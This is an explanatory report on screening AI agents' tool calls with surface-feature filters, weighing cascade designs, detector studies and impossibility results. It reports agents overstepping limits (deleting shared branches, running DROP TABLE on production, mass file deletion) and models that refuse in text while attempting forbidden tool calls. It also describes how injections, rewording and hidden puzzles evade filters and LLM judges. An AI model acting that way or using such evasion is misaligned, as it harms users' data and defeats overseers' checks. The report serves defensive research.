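# Does Screening AI Agents' Commands by Surface Text Features Give False Assurance?

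## What surface screening is and where it sits in an agent

Surface screening means allowing, blocking or escalating a text based on features that a program can count without interpreting the text, such as the share of punctuation, the share of capital letters, or the number of words from a list of suspicious words. These counts are called *surface statistics*. Email filters have long used them to catch spam, and developers now also use them in AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), sending email or editing files. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a reader can ignore, an agent's bad action may delete a database, so developers place filters between the model and its tools. A filter that counts characters is among the simplest to build and run.

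People disagree about whether such a filter should decide anything. Anyone can reword, translate or encode a request, which changes the counts but not the consequence of carrying it out. An operator has *false assurance* when they rely on a passed check more than its measured performance warrants. How much assurance a check warrants depends partly on the kind of filter, since most commercial products are trained language classifiers, not character counters. It also depends on whether testers gave the filter prompts typed into a chat, documents that an agent reads, or commands that an agent issues.

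### One request through the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the central cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model first assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, a list of the available tools and some background about the machine. The model then responds with either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If the response is a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

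Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. "Agent command" could mean either the user's sentence or the deletion, so this report calls the sentence an *instruction* and the deletion, which the agent issues as a tool call, an *outgoing command*.

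### Three points where a filter can stand

A *guardrail* is a separate filter around a model that inspects its inputs, outputs or tool calls. It is a *gate* if it decides whether an action goes ahead, rather than only logging or warning. In the agent loop, a guardrail can inspect text at any of three points: incoming text (the user's instruction), retrieved text (the files, web pages, emails and tool results the agent reads as it works), or the outgoing command before it runs. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists roughly the same classes as "input", "retrieval" and "execution" rails. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system, runs one check on user turns, one on tool results and one on any proposed action that would change something.

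The dangers differ from point to point. Incoming text may carry a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. Incoming or retrieved text may carry *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, injection arises because applications combine untrusted text with their own instructions in a single prompt. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker plants the text in material the agent will read, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with the agent directly. An outgoing command can be harmful even when no hostile text came in. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges how far the effects reach, an injection has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Of these, only injection involves hostile text that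 an earlier filter could find.

This is the main reason why a verdict at one point is weak evidence about another. In the branches case, the instruction and the list of branch names were both harmless, and a filter that read only those would have been right to pass them. The danger first appeared in the delete command. Conversely, a security bulletin may describe an attack at length while the agent's next command only saves a summary of it.

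What a model tells the user is a poor guide to its tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools with access to sensitive records, such as patient data, and prompted them to misuse those records. They looked for runs in which the model refused in its final message but attempted the forbidden action through its tool calls. Across 17,420 runs, they found 219 such cases under system prompts that expressly told the models to verify authorisation first. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a single simulated domain, models that complied fully in text-only settings could turn to high-risk behaviour once they had tools, even with the same prompts. Both experiments tested models, not filters, but they are relevant to any filter that checks what a model writes to the user and ignores its tool calls.

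A filter's position in the software also limits what it covers. According to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, if a guardrail checks only the model's prompt and response, nothing checks the tool parameters the model chooses before the tool runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that, in its agent toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, its GuardrailAgent class runs injection detection before and after each tool call, and jailbreak and personal-data checks at the agent's input and output. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, says the general rule behind such designs is to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and validate its output before anything executes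 it.

### From characters to a verdict

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen chat prompts and whose inputs include eight counted features. Three measure length, and the other five are the first five rows of the table. Keyword density, in the last row, is another common count. The keywords here are *delete*, *drop*, *erase* and *wipe*.

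| Statistic | Formula | "DELETE EVERY BACKUP NOW!!!" | "READ THE CHANGELOG FIRST!!!" | "please clear out every backup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation share | punctuation characters / all characters | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Uppercase share | capital letters / all characters | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Digit share | digits / all characters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Special-character share | characters that are neither letters nor digits, spaces included / all characters | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
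| Word repetition | 1 − (distinct words / all words) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword density | words on the list / all words | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The two shouted sentences have nearly identical values in the first five rows, but "DELETE EVERY BACKUP NOW!!!" would destroy every backup, while the other asks somebody to read a file. The polite request would also destroy every backup, yet it shares almost no surface features with the shouted command. Only keyword density separates the two shouted sentences, and it misses the polite request because "clear" is not on the keyword list. Adding "backup" to the list would raise that request's score to 0.20, but the harmless "please verify every backup" would then score 0.25.

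To turn such counts into a decision, a filter multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The designer may set the weights by judgement or fit them to labelled examples. With one threshold, the filter blocks everything above it and allows everything below. With two, it can also escalate scores between them to a more resource-intensive check or to a person. Majhi and colleagues' pipeline blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one below 0.35 and escalates the rest.

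Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 0.6 × uppercase share + 0.4 × punctuation share + 1.0 × keyword density. "DELETE EVERY BACKUP NOW!!!" then scores 0.76, and the filter blocks it. "READ THE CHANGELOG FIRST!!!" scores 0.51 and goes to a more intensive check, which can clear it. The polite request to destroy the backups scores 0, far below the escalation band, so it never reaches the more intensive check, however good that check is. This is called a *confident miss*. Other weights would change the scores, but none could raise the polite request's score much, because it has almost none of the features being measured.

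The example uses English instructions, but outgoing commands have very different surface features. The shell command `ls -la ./src/*.py`, which only lists files, has a punctuation share of 0.35, about three times that of the shouted sentences, while `rm -r backups`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, has 0.08. Neither command contains a capital letter. An operator can therefore learn very little from weights fitted to chat prompts about how the same filter would treat tool calls.

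Even chat prompts have no single normal level of punctuation to measure against. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, compared seven general-purpose and professional prompt collections and found that punctuation made up between 11% and 19% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks), depending on the collection. The differences reflect who wrote the prompts and in what format. Such counts are good at picking up style. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar ones, including the frequency of words in capitals and the share of words from a fixed list of 47, to tell agents apart by how they write. Some of those measures are useful for that purpose because they stay stable when the topic changes, but this is a drawback in a filter that has to detect what somebody is asking for.

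### Four kinds of filter

The counted features described above reduce a text to a handful of numbers, whereas keyword and regular-expression filters look for particular strings. A regular expression is a template for a family of strings, such as the word "delete" followed by any file name. A match usually determines the verdict without any score, so a filter's coverage depends entirely on who wrote its list of patterns. Such filters are fast (the one in Majhi and colleagues' pipeline takes under a millisecond), and AWS suggests them as a light check on tool parameters.

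Word-frequency classifiers mostly use TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in the text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word like "the" gets a weight near zero, while a rare word gets a high weight. The classifier then learns from labelled examples which words and short phrases tend to go with attacks. Majhi and colleagues' version for single words and pairs has about 15,000 features, compared with the eight hand-chosen ones, but it still counts words without interpreting them. It therefore has almost no basis for recognizing an attack that uses words absent from its training examples.

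Trained neural classifiers process words in context, so they can treat "clear out" and "delete" as similar. Some are compact models that only classify. Others are full language models that apply written criteria. One of these gates tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic instructs it to weigh an action's real-world impact over "the surface text of the invocation". Most commercial guardrails are neural classifiers, so a finding about character counts does not automatically apply to them. But a filter that interprets language does not necessarily judge actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that two well-known neural guards, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, sort chat text into fixed categories of harm and treat safety "as a property of text in isolation".

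### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, of which 50 are harmful, and that a filter produces these invented results:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 40/50 or 0.80, and the *miss rate* is the remainder, 0.20. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 19/950 or 0.02. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 40/59 or 0.68. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.

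Researchers often report F1 alone, but it depends on how common attacks are in the test. If only 5 of the 1,000 calls were harmful, the same filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 4 and wrongly flag about 20, and its F1 would drop to 0.28. Majhi and colleagues note that on one of their test sets, where 97% of the prompts are attacks, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. The miss rate and the false-positive rate are more informative for a gate, and an operator needs both.

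Reducing false alarms also tends to increase misses. When Anthropic tested its neural gate on outgoing commands, the fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first stage flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) makes the related point that a detector may rank malicious prompts above harmless ones on average and still be useless at the threshold an operator needs in practice. It notes that most real traffic is harmless, so even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. The paper also cites work on classifiers that flag ordinary prompts for containing words like "ignore" or "system", which shows that neural filters can rely on vocabulary too.

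### Three positions

Defenders of surface filters consider them a worthwhile first layer because they can settle most traffic with little computation and leave the doubtful cases to a better check. Majhi and colleagues take this view of filters for chat prompts. Opponents hold that surface text is not enough to determine whether an action is safe. *AgentTrust* (2026) extends the objection to neural chat moderators, which judge a destructive command by the words around it rather than by whether it can be undone. Others would judge the parsed command (its tool, target and arguments) and limit the agent's powers so that a wrong verdict does less damage. OpenAI's advice for security work is similar, combining checks on each proposed action with independent limits on files, networks and identities.

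## The case for a cheap surface filter in front of costlier checks

Defenders of surface filters point out that an agent's many tool calls produce a lot of text, and the first filter has to process all of it. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, therefore argues that this filter should be "fast, deterministic, non-promptable, and auditable".

### Speed, cost and verdicts that people can inspect

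Corll's own filter is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up learned weights for short runs of characters and flags a text if the total exceeds a threshold. Its median time per text is 0.13 milliseconds, while Prompt Guard 2, a compact neural classifier from Meta, took 49 milliseconds on the same machine. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to read a text and give a verdict. LLM judges took 1.5 to 5.9 seconds per prompt in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), and 3.7 to 6.8 seconds in the agent-injection tests of *CAITLYN* (2026). At four seconds a check, screening 200 tool calls would add more than 13 minutes to a task.

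A surface filter can also be much cheaper to run than a judge. The judges in *CAITLYN* cost roughly $700 to $1,000 per million checks, while Majhi and colleagues estimate $0.17 per million prompts for an SVM that counts words. Their figure is approximate because they combined timings from their own server with Amazon's list prices for rented machines, but no plausible correction would close a gap of several thousandfold.

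How much a surface filter saves depends heavily on what it replaces, and compact neural models are much closer to it in speed and cost. Mamba-130M, which Majhi and colleagues tested, takes 24 milliseconds and costs an estimated $6.80 per million prompts. In the prompt-dataset survey by Zhang and colleagues, 63 grammatical features took 3.0 milliseconds to compute on an ordinary processor, while neural representations took 5.7 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The grammatical features reached 91% of the neural F1 score, but the task was to tell prompts from other text, not to find attacks.

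A linear filter's scores are also easy to check. The same text always gets the same score, and an engineer can list the strings that produced it. Corll found that weaker versions had learned fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential", which identify prompts about sensitive subjects rather than attacks. The remedy was to rebuild the training data so that each type of attack had harmless counterparts similar in language, topic, format and length.

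The last advantage of a linear filter is that it doesn't follow instructions in the text it inspects. An LLM judge can, so an attacker can include instructions addressed to it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) added a short message addressed to the judge to about 210 malicious texts, and the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. Two neural classifiers, which only output a score, still caught every attack they had caught before, and each caught over 100 more because the added message resembled an attack. Any filter that doesn't follow instructions therefore has this advantage, whether it counts words or interprets them.

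A simple filter can be accurate too. On a test of 524 texts, Corll's SVM missed 10 of 248 attacks and wrongly flagged 31 of 276 harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 missed 138 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 harmless texts, and a set of 75 handwritten patterns caught only 14% of the attacks. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.4% accuracy for an SVM based on word frequencies, against 35.1% for ShieldGemma.

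Both comparisons favour the simple filter, because its developers trained it for the task being tested but used the neural model off the shelf. Corll's results were also much worse on 2,386 harmless documents that quote or discuss attacks. The SVM flagged 51.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%, so the SVM could block about half the security bulletins an agent tries to read. Corll also acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of attacks reworded to remove the telltale character sequences without changing their meaning.

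### The GuardChain study

Majhi and colleagues make a fairer comparison, because they train both the lightweight classifiers and the neural models on their own jailbreak data. They pooled nine public jailbreak collections and removed duplicates, which left 43,523 prompts. The lightweight classifiers use the frequencies of words, character sequences or both, always together with the eight counted features described earlier. The most accurate of them is LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. The neural models are Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, and the much smaller DeBERTa-v3 and Mamba-130M.

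The study has three tests. The random-split test uses prompts from the same nine collections as the training data. The scrambled-text test substitutes or disturbs characters in the prompts and inserts unusual ones. The held-out source test trains the lightweight classifiers on four collections and tests them on the other five.

| Classifier | Random split, F1 | Scrambled text, F1 | Held-out sources, F1 | Held-out sources, recall | Time per prompt | Estimated cost per million |
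|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (words) | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.424 | 0.27 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 | 0.26 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 0.98 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.48 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.687 | 0.795 | 0.67 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

On the random split, LightGBM's F1 is within 0.006 of Gemma-2B's at about a fifth of the cost. It missed 131 of 3,168 attacks and wrongly flagged 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts. However, it is no faster than Gemma-2B and saves money only because it runs on a CPU, which costs less to rent than a GPU. The SVM is a much better example of a fast filter, and its F1 is almost as high.

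These results are evidence for classifiers that use word frequencies, not for counting punctuation and capitals. Majhi and colleagues included the eight features in every version of their lightweight classifiers, so they didn't measure how much those features contributed. In an appendix, a simple model that used only word frequencies reached an F1 of 0.962 on the random split, and 0.896 with just the 100 most informative terms. The eight features therefore probably added very little.

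The result that seems to favor surface filters most, on scrambled text, probably comes from an unequal comparison. LightGBM scores 0.948 and Gemma-2B only 0.687. The paper describes the classifiers in this test as trained on clean text, but it also lists a scrambled training set. Elsewhere in the appendices, LightGBM scores only 0.346 on scrambled prompts, apparently after training on clean ones. Most likely, the higher-scoring LightGBM was trained on scrambled examples and Gemma-2B was not. If so, the test shows that a surface filter can learn particular kinds of scrambling from examples but fails badly without them.

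On the held-out sources, LightGBM caught only 26% of the attacks and Mamba-130M caught 98%, but this comparison is also doubtful. Majhi and colleagues used the same trained copy of Mamba for all three tests, and its training data probably included prompts from the held-out collections, though they don't confirm this. Such exposure greatly raises scores on this test. When the training data mixes all the sources, Gemma-2B's F1 rises from 0.795 to 0.997, and LightGBM's appears to rise from 0.412 to 0.991. It is better to compare LightGBM with the Gemma-2B that was not trained on the mixture, which caught about two and a half times as many attacks but still missed a third of all the attacks.

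The held-out test is also a poor measure of false alarms. It contains 3,196 attacks but only 100 harmless prompts, all from one collection. Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of those 100, and its F1 of 0.981 is slightly below what flagging every prompt would score. The attacks may also differ in kind from those in training. Corll inspected a set of prompts from JailbreakBench, the source of one held-out collection, and found direct requests for harmful content with no attempt to override the model's instructions. A filter trained to spot elaborate jailbreaks could miss those for reasons other than new wording. All three tests contain only chat prompts, so the study provides no direct evidence about screening the documents an agent reads or the commands it issues.

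### Why unfamiliar words produce confidence

A filter that met unfamiliar wording and became unsure would be fairly safe, because it would escalate. Word-frequency filters tend to do the opposite. A linear one computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the frequency of a known word, each w is that word's learned weight, and b is a constant. It then converts z to a probability of attack, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A word that never occurred in training has no weight, so it adds nothing to z.

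Suppose that b is −1 and that the weights are +2.5 for "pretend", −0.8 for "please" and −0.7 for "write", with each x equal to 1 if the word is present. A prompt containing only unknown words has z = −1 and p = 0.27. Adding "please" and "write", which are common in harmless prompts, lowers p to 0.08. GuardChain would allow both prompts without a further check, because its escalation band begins at 0.35. A prompt would score exactly 0.5 only if it contained all three known words, because the evidence for and against an attack would then cancel out. Such a filter is therefore uncertain when the evidence conflicts, but it treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

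Decision trees behave similarly. Many of their branches depend on whether a particular term is present, so an unfamiliar attack follows the "absent" branches, as ordinary harmless prompts do.

Majhi and colleagues report that 2,307 of the 3,196 held-out attacks (72.2%) were confident misses, but their tables imply a lower number. The 2,307 figure includes every attack that the pattern and LightGBM stages missed. Escalation to Mamba later recovered 397 of these, which means that LightGBM's predictions for them were low-confidence. At most 1,910 attacks, still a majority at 59.8%, can have been confident misses.

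As a possible remedy, the authors suggest measuring what share of a prompt's character sequences are unfamiliar to the filter and escalating the prompt when the share is high. They haven't tested this. The surface statistic would identify prompts the filter has little data on, which is a more modest aim than identifying dangerous ones, but it wouldn't help with an attack written in ordinary words.

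### Whether a second stage repairs the misses

GuardChain passes each prompt through regular-expression patterns, then LightGBM, and then Mamba if LightGBM's prediction is uncertain. Majhi and colleagues tested the full cascade and parts of it.

| Arrangement | Random split, F1 | Held-out sources, F1 | Held-out attacks caught | Harmless held-out prompts flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 3 |
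| Patterns, then LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.435 | 28% | 3 |
| Patterns, LightGBM, then Mamba | 0.911 | 0.573 | 40% | 7 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% | 42 |

Escalation helped, but the cascade still missed most of the held-out attacks because most of them never reached Mamba. A cascade's miss rate is c + e × m, where c is the share of attacks that the early stages clear, e is the share they escalate, and m is the final stage's miss rate on the escalated attacks. A better final stage reduces only m. Run on its own, Mamba missed about 80 of the 3,196 attacks, so replacing it with a perfect final stage would have raised the cascade's recall from 0.40 to at most about 0.43.

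The cascade was also slower than Mamba alone in all three tests, since LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba. It was cheaper, though. Majhi and colleagues put its cost at $3.58 per million held-out prompts, against $6.80 for Mamba, but they counted only the stage that settled each prompt. Escalated prompts also run through LightGBM, and including that brings the cost to about $4.15. The operator therefore saves less than $3 per million prompts and lets through more than half of the attacks. Mamba had probably been exposed to these collections, which would exaggerate the loss in recall, and its 42 false alarms would be intolerable in most products. These results therefore aren't enough to decide which arrangement to deploy, but they show that the cascade failed to combine the low cost of one stage with the high recall of the other.

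Adding a simple pattern filter can make detection less accurate. The filter looks for injection phrases and shell tokens. Putting it in front of LightGBM lowered F1 on the random split from 0.968 to 0.909, which implies roughly three times as many errors as the 199 that LightGBM made alone. The paper doesn't break down these errors, but if the filter blocks every match, most of them must be harmless prompts that were blocked. On the held-out sources, the same patterns caught one attack.

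An operator could widen the band of scores that count as uncertain. In the appendix test on scrambled text, widening it from 0.05 to 0.35 on either side of the midpoint raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82 with an SVM in front, but the cascade then escalated 55% of all prompts, which gives up much of the saving. Alternatively, the operator could let the filter block prompts but never clear them. This would remove confident misses, which occur when the filter clears an attack, but it would also remove nearly all of the savings, which come mainly from clearing harmless prompts. If 1% of prompts are attacks, a perfect filter that could only block would reduce the number of prompts sent to the expensive check by only 1%.

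Replacing the word counter with a neural classifier doesn't remove the problem. Biswas tested three such classifiers and an LLM judge on documents that contained hidden instructions, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts. When the instructions changed the model's task without containing anything harmful, the classifiers missed 69% to 97% of them and the judge missed 81%. The classifiers' thresholds were below 0.03, so any attack they missed had to score low, but the missed attacks' average scores were lower still, mostly below 0.01. Biswas concludes that a rule for deferring uncertain cases would let these attacks through, because their scores don't look uncertain.

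Layering can still work if something other than a single filter's doubt triggers the escalation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, describe a system, SCOUT, that predicts which of several detectors will be right about a given text, based on how they performed on similar texts. The chosen detectors vote, and a divided vote can send the text to an LLM judge. The test had 450 items, many of them instructions hidden in material that an agent might read:

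| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 65.1% | 26.7% | 0.1 s |
| GPT-4o as judge | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as the judge and took 40% less time, but it raised more false alarms. A cascade using the same detectors without the predictor missed 9.0% of attacks, also fewer than the judge. When Zhang, Li and colleagues passed the 16 attacks that SCOUT missed to a small agent with mock tools, it carried out every one, so the misses were not harmless.

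This is the best evidence here that lightweight detectors can improve on one that needs more compute, and it comes from text meant for agents. The improvement depends on having detectors that fail on different inputs, and several of them are neural. The predictor is itself a language model with four billion parameters, so SCOUT needs much more compute than a filter that counts characters. Its evaluation didn't include an adaptive attacker, someone who probes the system and changes the attack in response.

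### Escalating by what is at stake

The best reply for defenders of surface filters is to escalate actions based on how much damage they could do, rather than how uncertain the filter's score is. A deletion, payment or outgoing email would go to the stronger check even if the filter scored it as safe. Majhi and colleagues make a more limited recommendation, which is to consult the neural model before accepting a confident verdict if unfamiliar prompts are common. Operators will often not know when traffic has become unfamiliar, but they can know in advance which tools delete files or move money.

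A rough calculation supports this rule. In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 tool calls, the filter allowed 941, of which 10 were harmful, or about 1%. If a second check costs $0.001 per call and catches half of the remaining harmful calls, it pays for itself whenever a harmful call would do more than about 20 cents of damage. Delay is a more serious problem, and a rule based on stakes reduces it greatly. If only 10 of an agent's 200 calls could do lasting harm, checking just those at four seconds each takes 40 seconds, compared with about 13 minutes for all 200. *MAS-Guard*'s check on proposed actions already makes a similar distinction.

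The rule works only for outgoing commands, because an incoming prompt doesn't yet have definite stakes. "Clean up old branches" could lead to a harmless listing or to a deletion on a shared server. The stakes depend on the tool and its target, so surface statistics can't reveal them. The surface filter would handle only routine calls, such as searches and file reads. Some of these will bring injected text into the agent's context, but any damaging command that followed would go through the stronger check. The filter could still save time, but only on calls where a wrong verdict does little harm.

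## The case that surface text cannot decide whether an action is safe

Defenders who escalate by stakes already accept part of their opponents' argument, because they look at an action's tool and target instead of its wording. Opponents go further and argue that a command's characters don't determine how much harm it does, that a model can understand the same request in countless wordings, and that an attacker can choose the wording after learning what the filter measures. If the opponents are right, a filter's good score on past attacks puts no limit on its future miss rate.

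### The same command in a scratch folder and in production

The command `rm -r backups` is harmless if the folder holds yesterday's test files and disastrous if it holds a company's only copy of its accounts. Its safety also depends on whether the person who gave the instruction had the right to delete the folder. A filter that checks only the command's text cannot determine either of these things.

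*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymised case in which three developers had turned off the approval prompts on their coding agents. Two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table, on live production systems. The company lost nothing because both tables were temporary, and the developer had just created them and planned to rebuild them. But no control in place could have distinguished them from a critical table before the commands ran.

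The text of a command doesn't always show which files it will affect. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that points to a different folder, so a command that names one location can delete files in another.

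This limits every filter that reads only the command, including a neural one. Suppose a command is harmful in a fraction q of the cases where agents issue it. The filter gives the same verdict each time, so its error rate on that command is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q. If agents issue a deletion command 1,000 times and it does harm 10 times, the filter must either block the 990 harmless deletions or allow the 10 harmful ones. More training can't lower this minimum error rate, though information about the command's target could.

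Some text patterns are worth keeping, because q is often close to 0 or 1. Listing files is almost always safe and wiping a whole disk almost never is, so a simple pattern can handle both. Operators can also make the target visible in the text, for example by putting "prod" in the name of every production database. But patterns help least with deletions, payments and settings changes, which most need a gate because they are often legitimate and occasionally disastrous.

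### Many wordings for one meaning

As with the shouted and polite requests to destroy the backups, new wording changes a filter's counts but usually not what a model understands.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turned this observation into a theorem about filters on a model's output. They distinguish *syntactic* rules, which forbid particular strings, from *semantic* rules, which forbid meanings. A program can check a syntactic rule reliably, but a harmful message may still satisfy it. Their theorem concerns semantic rules. Suppose a model can produce only four messages, of which A and B are harmless and C and D are harmful, and the user and the model share a code in which A stands for C and B stands for D. A filter that has to block harmful content even in coded form, and can't determine which codes the user knows, must block A and B too, so the only consistent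 policies are to allow everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code it is given and that the recipient may know how to reverse it. It holds however much computing power the filter has. But it concerns a user who wants forbidden information from a model, and it doesn't extend to filters on incoming text. It also applies less strongly to outgoing commands, because a shell runs a command as written, whereas a person can decode a message by, for example, reading A as C.

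The exception is a command that contains its own decoding step, since the shell then runs the decoded output. For programs in general, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They acknowledge that real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, though predicting what hostile programs will do is still very hard. The theorem also doesn't prevent a gate from refusing every command it can't analyse, but doing so causes more false alarms. At the extreme, the operator allows only inputs and outputs from a pre-approved list, which Glukhov and colleagues accept as a real safeguard that makes the model much less useful.

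They also describe *mosaic prompts*, in which a user obtains harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful, such as ransomware. With a chatbot, the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits the threat, but an agent can supply that knowledge itself. For example, it might copy a confidential file into a shared folder and, several steps later, make the folder public. A filter that scores each tool call separately could pass both calls.

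Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address the case of a weak filter in front of a stronger model more directly. Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that is quick for the person who sets it and slow for everybody else. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n with a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

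r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Cryptographers believe that nobody can speed this up without knowing p and q. The setter does know them, and can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, and the setter finds the solution, 16, by calculating 2⁴. Anybody else has to square ten times. Real puzzles use primes far too large to guess and many more steps.

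Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful instruction with a key that is the solution to a puzzle, and hide the result in the arbitrary choices of wording that any prompt contains. They construct a model that recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary enough for a message to be hidden in one.

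A surface filter easily meets the theorem's condition that it be much faster than the model. But the theorem shows only that some models defeat all fast filters, and the model in the proof was built to do so. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, such as a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter is complete, but we still don't know from it how often a filter will fail when used with a model that people actually use. The theorem also adds little to the case against counting words, because a synonym can defeat a word counter without any cryptography. It is a stronger argument against expecting a guarantee from a much better, but still fast, neural filter.

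They prove a similar result for outputs. For any model, there is a second model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The second model is artificial, and so is the definition of harm, which counts an output as harmful when it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. Still, the result describes an extreme form of a familiar difficulty, where the harm depends on something about the world that the filter can't work out from the text.

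Trained filters can fail without any such construction. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 malicious instructions in cloud logs and similar records, which debugging agents read to diagnose software failures. Many of the instructions resembled routine repair advice. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source neural classifier each caught one of them, and Google's Model Armor caught none, although they detected the same instructions without the surrounding log text.

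Shah's study also supports an objection to this view. Checks on outgoing commands worked in some cases because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns. An attacker can phrase a request in any language, but the agent must issue a command that the shell accepts, which leaves much less room for variation. However, Shah gives no catch rate for these checks and used patterns to decide which commands counted as dangerous, so the test couldn't reveal dangerous commands that the patterns missed.

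Rewording can also weaken an attack. A model may misinterpret a heavily disguised request or not follow it, so some wordings may not work for an attacker. A later section covers measurements of how much detection falls under rewordings that still work.

### Choosing the wording after seeing the filter

Spam filtering is the best-studied precedent. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled it as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter is *naive Bayes*, which scores each word by

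log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) )

and flags an email if the sum of its scores exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the sum down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting the email through is worth. Suppose that an email is 3 points over and each added innocent word takes off 0.5. Six words are enough, and if each costs 1 unit and a delivered email is worth 20, the spammer adds them.

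Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 emails, of which 481 were spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, the filter missed all 481, and when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. A second filter, which accounted for how a spammer would have altered each email, missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. This large improvement depends on the strong assumptions that each side knows what the other gains and loses from each choice, that the spammer knows every word's score, and that the spammer doesn't realise the filter has adapted.

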